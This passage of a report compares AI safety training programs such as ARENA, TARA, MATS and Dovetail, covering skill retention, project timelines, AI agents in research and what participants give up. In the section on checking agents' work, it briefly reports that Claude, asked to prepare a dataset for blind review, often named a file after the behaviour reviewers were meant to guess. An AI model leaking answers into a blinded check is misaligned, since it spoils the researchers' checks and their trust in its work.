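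Other surgical studies mostly find that spacing helps too. According to *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a 2025 review, multiple studies have found that trainees retain skills significantly better after spaced practice than after a single sitting. These studies had only 9 to 24 people per group, so they are a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Less evidence exists on whether the effects of bootcamps that surgeons attend early in their training last. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for new ear, nose and throat surgeons, reports benefits for up to six months and uncertain effects after that.

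### Short bootcamps for PhD students

Feldon and colleagues studied research training directly, following 294 students who began life-science PhDs at 53 US institutions in 2014. Forty-eight of them attended a short program in the summer before or after their first year. Some were bootcamps of two days to two weeks, and others were "bridge" programs of four to eight weeks that also helped students settle into academic life.

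The researchers collected a research proposal or report from each student before the PhD began and at the end of each of the first two years. Two experts scored each one without knowing who had written it. The researchers also checked students' publications and surveyed them about their confidence, their advisors and their sense of belonging.

Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons and found that students who had attended a short program did no better than those who hadn't. Chance alone would produce about six differences that look significant. They found two or four, depending on which background factors they controlled for. All of these favored students who hadn't attended, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

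This result casts serious doubt on satisfaction scores as evidence that bootcamps work, because participants in earlier studies had rated similar programs highly. It is weaker evidence that the programs achieved nothing. With only 48 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.44 standard deviations, by a standard calculation that ignores the correction for multiple comparisons. A benefit of that size would put the average participant ahead of about two-thirds of peers who hadn't attended. The study could easily have missed a smaller one.

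The students also chose whether to attend, or their departments chose for them. The researchers adjusted for gender, ethnicity, international status and earlier research experience, but students who felt less prepared may still have been more likely to sign up.

Word (2017) replied to the study in *When Do Workshops Work?* on behalf of the Carpentries, an organization that teaches researchers programming and data skills in two-day workshops. Word's strongest objection is that the study pooled programs with different aims. If ten of the 48 students had learned to write grant proposals and another ten had learned statistics, averaging all 48 could hide a benefit to each group. Word also points out that PhD students go on to take courses and work in labs, where those who didn't attend a program can catch up. In most other settings, nobody teaches the material again.

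That second objection applies well to ARENA, since few people will take another course on interpretability afterward. Also, 23 of the study's 48 participants were trained in computer programming, but none of the instruments that Feldon and colleagues describe tests programming. Their results are better evidence about whether a bootcamp teaches people to design and write up research than about whether it teaches them to code, so they are a bigger problem for critics who want ARENA to replace its exercises with research sprints than for ARENA itself.

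Even so, Word accepts that people would learn more if the same hours were spread over several weeks, and defends short courses mainly for cases where teachers or students can't manage anything longer. The Carpentries' evidence of lasting benefit is a survey of 530 former participants, 77% of whom said they were more confident with the tools than before the workshop. This isn't a measure of skill, though greater confidence may be a worthwhile result for a two-day course.

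### Intensive university courses

University courses are the closest comparison to the choice between ARENA and TARA, since both versions last for weeks and teach difficult material. The case for spacing is much weaker for these courses.

*How Much Do Students Remember Over Time?* (Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario, 2020) compared courses taught in full days over one or two weeks with courses taught in a weekly three-hour lecture for 12 weeks. Students took follow-up quizzes over the next year. They remembered less each time, but the council reports that the condensed format made no difference to how much they forgot. More than 95% of students in the condensed courses said they preferred that format, while 17% of first-year students and 25% of fourth-year students in the weekly courses would have chosen the condensed format. Students' opinions of a format seem to depend heavily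 on which one they are in, which is a reason to discount the surveys in which ARENA's participants call five weeks "just right".

LaFountain's *The effect of scheduling format on long-term retention* studied graduate counseling students who took a course in research methods and statistics. Six months later, the schedule of the course made no difference to their test results, but older students scored higher.

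By contrast, Feldon and colleagues describe one study in which first-year students understood statistics concepts better when they covered the same material in six months rather than eight weeks. The six-month group did better both during the course and right after it. The university had shortened the course as part of a wider reform, so the two groups came from different years and other changes could have affected their results.

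The main weakness of these comparisons is that nobody assigned students to a format at random. Kucsera and Zimmaro cite an earlier review which found that students in intensive courses do as well as or better than those in traditional courses. They suggest that more motivated students may choose intensive courses, in which case equal results could hide a disadvantage of the format. The problem is worse for ARENA because it turns down most applicants.

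*Implementing Distributed Practice in Statistics Courses* reports that university statistics students who spread out their practice problems did clearly better on a later memory test than students who crammed the problems before a deadline. The benefit appeared only after the problems were made compulsory, when 105 students (81%) completed them. In a first attempt with voluntary problems, 29% of students did them in the cramming condition and only 12% in the spaced one. A part-time course therefore gains little from the days between sessions if its students don't practise on those days.

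*How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact the Development of Professional Research Skills* (2026) reports that students in a two-year program had higher ratings of their research skills and more publications than students in a one-year program. The two groups were equally likely to go to graduate school. The comparison doesn't test spacing, because the longer program added a year of research at a similar intensity, and its advantages may come from the extra hours.

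### How far the evidence applies to a five-week bootcamp

ARENA spreads practice out, unlike the massed practice that Moulton and colleagues tested. Its participants sleep between sessions, have weekends off and use PyTorch throughout the round. Someone who struggles to train a network in the first week will train more of them in the third. For skills that recur, a bootcamp already provides about 25 spaced sessions.

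Moving from no gap between practice sessions to a short one may bring most of the benefit. *Optimizing Distributed Practice* reports two experiments in which longer gaps first raised test scores sharply and then slowly lowered them, with the best gap improving recall by up to 150%. Surgical studies have had trouble finding a best gap. *No difference between using short and long intervals* (Tang, Østdal and colleagues, 2023), a randomized trial of training on a keyhole surgery simulator, found that the length of the gaps made no difference once practice was spaced.

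Long, infrequent sessions may even be worse than short, frequent ones. *Towards best practice in developing motor skills*, a review of surgical simulator training, describes a German study of 40 novices who trained over three weeks. Twenty practiced one or two tasks every workday, and the other 20 did all six tasks in each of three longer sessions. The daily group did better on most of the exercises. This result supports neither ARENA's schedule nor TARA's, because both use full days. A course of one hour every weekday might help participants retain more than either, though an hour is too short for many programming exercises.

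Spacing also works only if people return to the same material. A topic that ARENA covers in one day may get one Saturday at TARA, so TARA's students get spaced practice on it only if they go over it again during the week. Both programs could easily fix this by starting each session with a short exercise from an earlier week. A bootcamp could also hold a few review days in the months after it ends, which would help the ARENA 8.0 participants who wanted more time to go back over the material.

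Whether people keep using their skills after a course may matter more than how the course spaced its sessions. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without further use, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Programming skills may fade faster, because people lost mental skills more quickly than physical ones in an older review of 53 articles, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998).

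Someone who starts a research job right after a bootcamp gets enough spaced practice from the job, but it is less clear how many participants do this. Only six of ARENA 8.0's 26 participants had a full-time safety job lined up when it ended. Some of the other 20 will have used the skills in a PhD or their own research, but a person who spends six months looking for work could lose much of what they learned. The argument that participants use their skills at once is convincing for the minority with a job or fellowship lined up.

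Forgetting is also less of a problem for programmers than for surgeons, who can't stop halfway through an operation to reread the instructions. An engineer who has forgotten how to build a DQN agent can open ARENA's notebooks, which are free online. For an employer, the important question is how long that engineer needs to get back to their earlier level, and none of the studies above measured this for anything like machine learning.

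Selective admission makes these results even harder to apply to fellowships. *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* found, in an experiment with 61 primary school pupils solving math problems, that the effect of spacing depended on how well the pupils did in their first practice. If this also holds for adults, the best schedule for a doctoral student who passed ARENA's coding test could differ from the best schedule for someone who has just learned Python.

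Taken together, the evidence gives good reason to distrust a one-day workshop and only weak reason to prefer 25 Saturdays to five weeks.

### Why ARENA and TARA don't settle the question

ARENA and TARA teach from the same notebooks at very different speeds, but they also differ in whom they admit, how many hours they take, which topics they cover and how much time they leave for projects. If one group remembered more, any of these other differences could be the reason, rather than the speed.

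ARENA's and TARA's surveys also measure different things. ARENA asked participants on the last day how confident they were in doing certain tasks. TARA asked participants each week whether they could explain the previous week's main ideas to a newcomer, and most were moderately to very confident. A person can explain how a transformer works without being able to build one, and the reverse is also common.

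ARENA's last-day survey includes a short delay, because participants had finished the transformer material three weeks earlier. On average, they rated their ability to build a simple transformer from scratch at 9.2 out of 10, up from 6.6 before the course, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves a 10. Their confidence had lasted through three weeks of other work, but the survey didn't test whether they could still build one. Neither ARENA nor TARA has checked participants' skills six months later. TARA's one-year follow-up recorded fellowships and jobs, not skills.

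### A study that would settle it

The two organizations could answer the question together by recruiting people who could attend either format and randomly assigning them to five weeks of full-time study or to 25 Saturdays. Both groups would study in person for 25 eight-hour days, with the same exercises, teachers and capstone. Participants would log any study outside these hours, since the Saturday group would have many more free evenings for it.

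Everyone would take a coding test before the course, on their last day and six months after that. The Saturday group would finish about 20 weeks later than the bootcamp group, so each person's six months would have to start from their own last session. Each test would use new problems of equal difficulty, such as building a small transformer from an empty file, finding the error in a training loop and designing an evaluation for an unfamiliar model. As with the rat in the surgical trial, the evaluation problem would show whether people can use the skill somewhere new. Graders wouldn't know which group a person was in.

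Participants should first work without notes or AI tools, and then with both. The first part would measure what they remember, and the second would come closer to measuring what they could do at work. If the bootcamp group did worse without help but just as well with it, the forgetting would matter little in practice.

The researchers would also need to test people who dropped out and count them in their original group. Otherwise, a format that drove away its weaker students would look better than it was. They should ask how much each person had used the skills since the course, because if the groups differed only among people who hadn't used them, the remedy would be review sessions rather than a different program length.

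The study would need more participants than any one round has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it would need about 64 people in each group at the final test, or 128 in total. That is nearly five times as many as finished ARENA 8.0. If a fifth of participants missed the final test, the organizers would have to recruit 160. TARA's recent growth makes that number plausible across several cities, though ARENA would need more than one round to teach its half of the participants.

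Even a clear result would apply only to people who could manage either schedule. Someone who can't leave a job for five weeks can't choose the five-week format, and the study wouldn't show whether that person would remember more from 25 Saturdays than from studying alone.

ARENA could start with a much simpler study. It already writes a coding test for applicants, so it could write a second one on its curriculum and give it to participants on the last day and again six months later. The results would show how much people forget in the six months after five weeks of full-time study, though without a Saturday group they wouldn't show which schedule is better. If graduates had kept nearly all of their skills, the main objection to learning quickly would be much weaker.

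## How much time a research project needs

Even someone who remembers everything from a bootcamp may need months to finish a first research project. Most projects go through five stages: learning the area, choosing a question, running small pilot experiments, running the main experiments, and writing up the results for submission. The stages overlap, and people often have to look for another question after a pilot fails.

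### An illustrative 12-week project

The project below is fictional, and the time for each stage is a guess. The fellow programs well but has never done research, works alone for 40 hours a week, and meets with a mentor once a week. The subject is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

| Week | Stage | What the fellow does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning the area | Reads about 15 papers and gets a small open model running |
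| 2 | Learning the area | Reproduces a published test of sycophancy |
| 3 | Choosing a question | Takes three ideas to the mentor and picks one: if a model learns not to accept wrong math answers, does it also stop accepting wrong medical claims? |
| 4 | Pilot experiments | Trains the model on 300 examples, after which it contradicts even users who are right |
| 5 | Pilot experiments | Adds examples in which the user is right, which solves the problem |
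| 6 | Main experiments | Builds the full dataset and repeats the training |
| 7 | Main experiments | Tries two other models |
| 8 | Main experiments | Finds a scoring error and reruns the previous week's work |
| 9 | Main experiments | Checks whether ordinary math training has the same effect |
| 10 | Writing and submission | Makes the figures and writes a first draft |
| 11 | Writing and submission | Revises the draft and runs one missing experiment |
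| 12 | Writing and submission | Submits to a workshop and presents a poster |

This fellow is fairly lucky, since each of the two mistakes takes only about a week to fix. If the pilots had shown that the idea didn't work at all, the fellow would have needed three more weeks to choose and pilot a new question, leaving only week 9 for the main experiments.

The next table shows how the same fellow might divide up a shorter or longer program, in weeks.

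| Stage | 5-week program | 12-week program | 20-week program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the area | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing a question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pilot experiments | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Main experiments | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Writing and submission | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In a five-week program, the mentor has to supply the research question, so the fellow learns how to run an experiment but gets no practice in choosing one. The fellow has time to test one model, but not to try others or to rule out the effect of ordinary math training. The result is a short write-up of a finding that might not hold for any other model.

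A fellow with 20 weeks has time to choose and pilot one question, abandon it, and then choose and pilot another. For a newcomer, this chance to recover from a bad choice may be the biggest gain. The fellow can also test more models and subjects, and get comments from outside the program before submitting.

Fellowships differ a lot in how long they let people explore. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow in the January to March 2026 cohort, describes a team that spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small tests. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams took two weeks at most. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda runs five weeks of online training before the main program, so fellows who continue to the 12-week program get 17 weeks in all.

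Money, contacts and larger teams can speed up a project. The MATS fellow learned from casual dinner conversations that other people were already working on two ideas the fellow would otherwise have pursued. The fellow also ran experiments overnight at first, then realized that 32 processors could do in half an hour what two did in eight hours. MATS paid for the computing from a budget of $1,000 per fellow per week, which it has since doubled to encourage more ambitious projects. LASR Labs puts three or four people on a paper and finishes it in 13 weeks.

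Some experiments can't be sped up. A failure that appears only after an AI agent has worked alone for days takes days to observe, whereas testing whether a model gives in to a user takes seconds. If each run takes three days and the fellow needs each result to plan the next run, four weeks of main experiments allow only nine runs.

### Three months of mathematics at Dovetail

Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of systems that act to achieve goals), ran its first fellowship in the winter of 2024–25. Over three months, it paid four fellows $25 an hour for a total of about 1,000 hours.

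The fellows wrote four explanations of existing theory, two posts with small original results, and two opinion pieces. They wrote no papers, and the group's leader thought none of their results deserved one yet. They had spent most of the three months getting up to speed. The same thing had happened in an earlier project the leader ran at AI Safety Camp, with mostly different people. The leader extended the fellowship by four months, expecting a much better chance of results.

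The fellows did less than three months of full-time work, though. A thousand hours among four people is 250 hours each, or about six weeks at 40 hours a week. If they kept the same pace through the extension, each would work about 580 hours in seven months, only slightly more than a LASR participant works in 13 weeks.

The leader gave several reasons for the lack of papers, including the subject. In an experimental project, people can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyze the results within three months, and they often have a coherent paper even if the results surprise them. But someone who fails to prove a theorem may have nothing to report. The leader also said that a professor with an established lab can more easily carve out a small project for a newcomer.

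The leader also suspected that they lacked skill as a mentor, since other researchers had produced similar results in three months. Each fellow had chosen a separate project, so they collaborated less, and the leader couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four. Asking fellows to write explanations may also have taken time away from new results. The leader had also not yet produced a result in three years of research. One mentor and four fellows are too few to tell how much of the delay came from the mathematics and how much from the mentoring.

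Dovetail's next round lasted 10 weeks, with a possible extension to a year. In its call for applications, Dovetail (2025) estimated that people need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the ideas relate to the research problems. It said results seemed to take longer than 10 weeks, and it asked only for some kind of write-up at the end.

One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, was much faster, finishing a paper by 4 February 2026, at most 14 weeks after joining in November 2025. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) starts from an existing theorem about agents that are nearly optimal at a wide range of goals. An observer can reconstruct an approximate model of such an agent's environment by giving the agent many goals and watching what it does. The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the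 full state of its environment. Cifuentes removed both assumptions and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

This project had an unusually clear starting point, because the earlier theorem had a proof to adapt and Dovetail's call had already suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result. By contrast, Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate who joined in the same month, spent the fellowship writing an introduction to computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in random processes. The two fellows may also have known very different amounts of mathematics when they started. Still, Cifuentes's paper shows that theoretical work can fit into three months when someone has already found a precise question, though learning a field well enough to find such a question takes longer.

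### How a fixed length affects the choice of project

A fixed end date can influence which projects people attempt, whatever the program's length. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner writes that a short program calls for easier projects, which people can find in almost any area, while a fixed end date calls for projects that take a predictable amount of time. This suits engineering better than conceptual work, where people often try several unpromising ideas before they find a good one.

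Suppose two projects each take 10 weeks on average. The first always takes between 9 and 11 weeks. The second takes 4 weeks if the initial idea works and 16 if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely. In a 12-week program, the first project always gets finished and the second gets finished half the time. If unfinished work is worth nothing, the second project has to be twice as valuable when finished to have the same expected value. A guaranteed four-week extension would remove this disadvantage because the second project would always get finished too.

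Steiner interviewed some of the camp's participants and mentors. They accepted that the camp was short and said they hadn't been as ambitious as possible because they wanted to produce something they could be proud of. Many valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Steiner guessed that testing whether research suited them made up 35% of the camp's value and the research itself only 15%. If that's right, participants lose little by choosing a safe project, though this choice does more harm in a fellowship that aims to produce research.

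Steiner wasn't sure that closer supervision would help, because mentors' ideas can also take an unpredictable amount of time. The camp's program coordinator thought this was likely. At least half of the teams in the camp at the time had ended up exploring something different from what their mentors had planned.

The coordinator also broadly agreed with Steiner about length. At the time, the online edition lasted about five months from first meetings to final presentations. The coordinator expected later editions to become longer, more intensive, or both if they specialized in less explored areas. The online camp hasn't clearly become longer or more intensive. Its 11th edition gave projects 14 weeks at 10 hours a week.

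Short programs probably do steer newcomers toward quick experimental questions, but nobody has measured how strongly. Steiner cites AI Safety Camp's format to explain why it hosts so many machine learning projects. Dovetail's leader noticed that most papers from AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS came from projects built around experiments. But this could also be because applicants often know machine learning already, and because the available mentors may mostly do experimental work. A short program can focus entirely on mathematics, as Dovetail's does, if the organizer accepts a write-up instead of a paper.

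Extensions should weaken the effect of program length on project choice, since fellows can start something they don't expect to finish in the main program. Most of MATS's 2024 extension fellows published in some form after four more months. To test for this effect, a program could ask the same mentors to propose one set of projects for a 12-week fellowship and another for a six-month one, then have outsiders compare the two sets without knowing which was which.

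### What AI agents can speed up

AI agents can now do much of the work in the middle of a project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents one problem at a time, such as sycophancy or deception in a small language model. The teams had up to 48 hours to try to improve the model's scores on several safety tests without damaging its general abilities. The agents read the literature, invented training methods, and tested each with about half an hour of training on a single processor.

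For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The contest favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' final score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. A fellow with 12 weeks could revise an idea many times, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare the agents with anyone who had that chance. Even so, no fellow could try 150 methods in two days.

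The fictional sycophancy project would suit these agents well. Its pilots and main experiments take six of the 12 weeks. If agents doubled the speed of that work, the project would take nine weeks. Even if the experiments took no time, the fellow would still need six weeks to learn the area, choose a question and write the paper. AI tools can also help with reading and writing, but a newcomer still has to understand the result well enough to defend it.

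Someone also has to check the agents' work. The MATS fellow used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all coding and settled on running two experiments at a time. The fellow had tried running four but couldn't supervise them properly, and all four had serious logical flaws. When the fellow asked for a blind review of a dataset, Claude often created a file whose name included the behavior reviewers were supposed to guess. This is one person's experience with models from early 2026, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But if checking takes longer than coding, faster coding saves less time than it seems to.

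Agents can also decide which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts worked on eight machine learning problems, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the strongest human attempts with about 43% of the computing time (margin of error 23% to 87%). In an earlier comparison that MATS lists among its fellows' work, people scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours.

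Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, so their result may not apply to questions that lack either. But it does mean that once someone has chosen the problem and how to measure success, agents can design the experiments as well as write the code. Fellows can no longer assume that people will do the design.

### Learning to judge what is worth doing

AI models are less reliable at choosing which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and the paper estimates that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points.

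Researchers find these judgments difficult too. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only the judgments they felt strongly about, they agreed 68% of the time. The 77% applies to a final set from which Baig and colleagues also removed the closest calls. Some early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work.

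Political science shows a similar pattern. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models propose studies of American politics and compared them with published work by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher. Graders judged the newest models' study designs more convincing than Snyder's but mostly found the models' questions less valuable. However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, so the models may have been judged against a standard that people can't define either.

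Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *IdeaTaste*. They had models write proposals based on research available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions fairly well but did far worse on specific approaches. However, the test rewards models for predicting what people will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

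A fellow could therefore finish experiments much faster without learning any faster which experiments matter. In the 12-week example, the fellow chooses one question and sees how it turns out. If AI tools halve experiment time, the fellow could spend the three weeks saved on choosing and piloting a second question, which would otherwise require a longer program. Or the fellow could add more models to the first paper, which would make it stronger but give the fellow no more practice in choosing questions.

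Fellows can also practice judgment without finishing a project each time. A program could copy the exercise from TASTE by having fellows score several proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and score them again. This would take an afternoon. It would teach them what experienced researchers think, but they would learn only later whether those researchers were right.

Some mentors already test applicants for research taste. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that many of MATS's experimental groups for summer 2026 asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and that about 394 people took the test.

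### No published measurement from the programs

No fellowship appears to have published a measurement of how much AI tools shorten its participants' projects, and usage data can't substitute for one. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over that period. This suggests that people were giving the tool more valuable work, but it doesn't show how much sooner they finished.

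Recent changes in program length don't show the effect of AI tools either, since neither Anthropic nor Constellation has cited those tools as a reason for its change. MATS responded to its fellows' need for computing by paying for more of it rather than shortening the program. Programs may well use faster experiments to attempt harder projects in the same number of weeks.

A program could measure how long each stage of a project takes by recording when each fellow settles on a question, gets a first pilot result and finishes a draft. If pilot results came earlier with each cohort but settling on a question took as long as ever, organizers would know where the remaining time was going. They would also need to record how ambitious each project was, since a harder project could hide the time that AI tools had saved.

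AI agents also change which projects make sense for a short program. The projects that best fit a fixed end date have a clear score and quick experiments, and agents are best at this kind of work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues for handing such tasks to AI so that people can work on understanding threats, inventing new measures and explaining surprising results. A 12-week fellowship could follow this advice by letting agents run more of the experiments and giving fellows five weeks instead of two to find a question.

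## What participants give up and what intensity costs them

Fellows have to take time for a program from a job, a degree, family life or sleep. They bear the strain of the work itself, and they give up pay and other opportunities.

### Hours and strain

MATS asks for 40 hours a week, but many fellows seem to work far more. A fellow in its winter 2026 cohort thought that most people there worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays, occasionally 14, and another 2 to 8 hours over the weekend. That comes to 52 to 68 hours a week, or roughly 620 to 820 hours over 12 weeks, compared with the official 480. This is one person's guess about other people's schedules, and it may be too high because people who stay late are easier to notice than people who leave earlier.

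The fellow found the pace surprisingly sustainable and credited MATS. Meals arrived at the door, and staff handled everything from monitors to leaks. A 60-hour week with no cooking, shopping or commuting may well be less tiring than a 50-hour week with all three.

People in part-time programs get no such help, and their weeks can be just as intense once their other work is counted. Someone with a 40-hour job who gives SPAR 20 hours a week also works 60 hours, and still has to do their own chores. With TARA, the same person would work about 50 hours.

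The best survey evidence on work-rest balance comes from MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, whose fellows could live and work on the same site. MATS had worried that this would blur the line between work and rest. Rocket and colleagues report that of the 56 fellows who answered the survey at the end of the program, 44 felt the balance was appropriate, 8 (one in seven) thought they had worked too much, and 4 thought they hadn't worked enough. The survey didn't ask about hours, so a fellow who called the balance appropriate might have worked 40 hours a week or 65.

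Serious difficulties seem to affect a small number of fellows, so averages would hide them. MATS employs a Community Manager, who helps with conflicts and emotional problems and refers fellows to health services. In summer 2023, according to MATS, about 15% of fellows had most of the meetings with this person, while around half of the cohort had just one. The following winter, the median fellow gained no productive hours from this support, but the cohort gained 170 in total. One fellow said the Community Manager had noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break. Another realized, while talking to a research manager, that they were almost constantly short of sleep. If MATS cut these jobs, its average ratings might hardly change, but a few fellows would have a much worse time.

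Frequent deadlines also add pressure. The winter 2026 fellow's team presented its results to mentors every Thursday, and the fellow found it a little soul-crushing to learn that a whole day's work had been doomed from the start. Still, it is better to discover such a problem at a weekly meeting than in week ten.

Other programs offer only scattered evidence, such as complaints about pace at ARENA 8.0 and stress among participants in the Finnish bootcamp. A program could learn much more by giving participants a standard burnout questionnaire on the first day, the last day and three months later, since people can get through 12 hard weeks and feel the effects afterward.

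### What long hours do to output and health

Working 60 hours a week doesn't necessarily produce 50% more than working 40. The economist John Pencavel studied British munitions workers in the First World War and found that their output rose in proportion to their hours up to a point, after which each additional hour added less.

Munitions work is only loosely comparable to research, because it was repetitive and physical, and workers kept it up for far longer than 12 weeks. Tired researchers may also make mistakes as well as slow down, and a scoring error made at 11 p.m. can waste the following week. But fellows spend part of their long days waiting for experiments to finish, which is less tiring than operating a lathe.

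Trainee doctors are a closer comparison in one respect, since they work long hours to learn. The American Medical Association article *Do more work hours mean higher resident physician burnout?* describes a 2024 survey of 540 of them. Those who worked longer hours reported more stress, but the researchers found no significant link between hours and burnout. The doctors with longer hours also rated their own competence higher, which may mean that they learned more or only that they felt more confident.

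Another comparison, however, suggests that long hours do contribute to burnout. The AMA's *Half of physician residents and fellows report burnout symptoms* reports that trainee doctors work about 60 hours a week, 20 more than people of similar age in other fields. When researchers took these hours into account, the trainees had a lower risk of burnout than the other workers.

Both results can be right. If nearly all of the 540 doctors worked very long weeks, the survey had few people on normal hours to compare them with. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *General Surgery Resident Publishes Research about Burnout* explains that the survey also looked at specialties with high burnout at a single point in time. It could therefore have missed people who had burned out and already left.

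Medical training lasts for years and includes night shifts, whereas a fellowship lasts a few months. Long hours are therefore less of a worry at a five-week bootcamp than in Astra's five months, and they matter most for someone who goes straight from MATS's main program into a year of extensions. One reader of the winter 2026 fellow's account doubted that anyone could sustain such a drive for years, and thought it could make people worse at asking whether their work was worth doing. That could weaken the judgment about research questions that fellows are there to develop.

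### Pay given up

Most staff at an AI safety nonprofit earn at least $150,000 a year, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*. An engineer on a $150,000 salary would earn about $2,900 a week before tax.

MATS pays $1,600 a week, the Anthropic program pays $3,850 a week, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists $8,400 a month. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, accommodation and meals. The table shows what the engineer would gain or lose by taking unpaid leave for each program.

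| Program | Length | Stipend | Pay given up | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | none | none | none |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | none | $14,400 | −$14,400 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $34,600 | −$15,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $66,700 | $50,000 | +$16,700 |
| Astra | 5 months | $42,000 | $62,500 | −$20,500 |

Five weeks at ARENA cost this engineer almost as much as 12 weeks at MATS, because MATS pays a stipend and ARENA doesn't. Astra lasts nearly twice as long as MATS but costs only a third more. An Anthropic fellow gains money overall. For anyone worried about money, the stipend matters more than the program's length.

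The loss also depends heavily on the participant's current salary. Stipends are equivalent to $83,200 a year at MATS, $100,800 at Astra and $200,200 at Anthropic, and people who earn less than their program's rate gain money by taking part. An engineer earning $300,000 would lose about $50,000 at MATS, more than three times as much as the one earning $150,000.

LASR Labs pays participants £15,000 for 13 weeks, equivalent to £60,000 a year, up from £11,000 in the summer 2026 round. MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks that summer, and its stipend has since risen by 28%.

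These figures leave out tax, pension contributions, health insurance and housing. MATS provides housing, while LASR's participants have to pay for it from their stipend. Free housing in Berkeley is worth thousands of dollars to someone who can give up or sublet a flat at home, but very little to someone who has to keep paying a mortgage. An engineer with two weeks of paid leave could attend ARBOx without losing any pay, but would give up a holiday.

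The engineer loses no pay by doing TARA but gives up about 143 hours of free time. At the engineer's hourly wage of $72, that time would be worth about $10,300, which is not far below the cost of ARENA. Most people probably wouldn't value a Saturday that highly, and some would enjoy the course. But someone who already works long weeks might value their only free day at more than their wage.

### How the cost differs between people

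A student with no other plans for the summer gives up almost nothing and receives a stipend and a room. A student who turns down an internship at a tech company to join a fellowship may give up higher pay and a chance at a permanent job.

PhD students mainly give up time on their thesis. They may lose none if their supervisor lets the fellowship project become a chapter. Otherwise, a 12-week program can delay graduation by about three months, and the student may need to find funding for those extra months. International students also face visa restrictions. For example, Constellation accepts some student visas for Astra, but only with approval from the student's university.

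An engineer whose employer refuses unpaid leave has to resign. Three months of job hunting after the program would then cost another $37,500 in pay, over twice the engineer's loss during MATS itself. The winter 2026 fellow advises newcomers to look for jobs during the extension rather than the main program, because a good reference from a mentor is worth more than the time spent on interviews. This works well for fellows who get an extension, but the others may finish with no income and no applications under way.

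Parents make sacrifices that a stipend doesn't make up for. A parent who moves to Berkeley for the 12 weeks of MATS has to either leave the children behind or bring them along. MATS will consider remote participation for people with family obligations if the mentor agrees. But Rocket and colleagues found that remote fellows in winter 2023-24 added fewer professional contacts than those on site, so a parent who stays home loses some of the program's value. TARA doesn't require a move, but it takes 14 Saturdays, and someone else has to give up time to look after the children on those days. TARA's surveys don't include these caregivers.

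### What fellows would otherwise have done

MATS has asked two cohorts what they would have been doing without the program. In summer 2023, when fellows could give several answers, 50% said they might have done independent research, 46% said they might have studied on their own, and 41% said they might have worked at a tech company.

The next winter, 24% of fellows would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% (eight people, seven of them students) would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a tech company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. One fellow would have gone to Astra. If each fellow gave only one answer, 37% would have done alignment research anyway.

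What a fellow gives up can be very different from what AI safety gives up. An engineer who leaves a tech job for 12 weeks may lose $15,400, but AI safety loses nothing because the engineer wasn't working on it. An independent researcher may gain money by joining MATS, but the field loses whatever they would have discovered alone. To benefit the field, MATS therefore has to improve the independent researcher's work, whereas it only has to get the engineer started on useful research.

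Fellows who answered a survey thought MATS was worth what they gave up for it. In summer 2023, 17 of the 60 fellows filled in an optional survey comparing MATS with their alternative. Nine said they would have spent the time "somewhat less usefully" without MATS, and eight said "much less usefully". The cohort also rated the improvement in its technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, where 1 meant no improvement over the summer they would otherwise have had. But everyone who answered had chosen MATS and could only guess how the alternative would have gone. People who chose to work at a tech company might have said the same about their summer.

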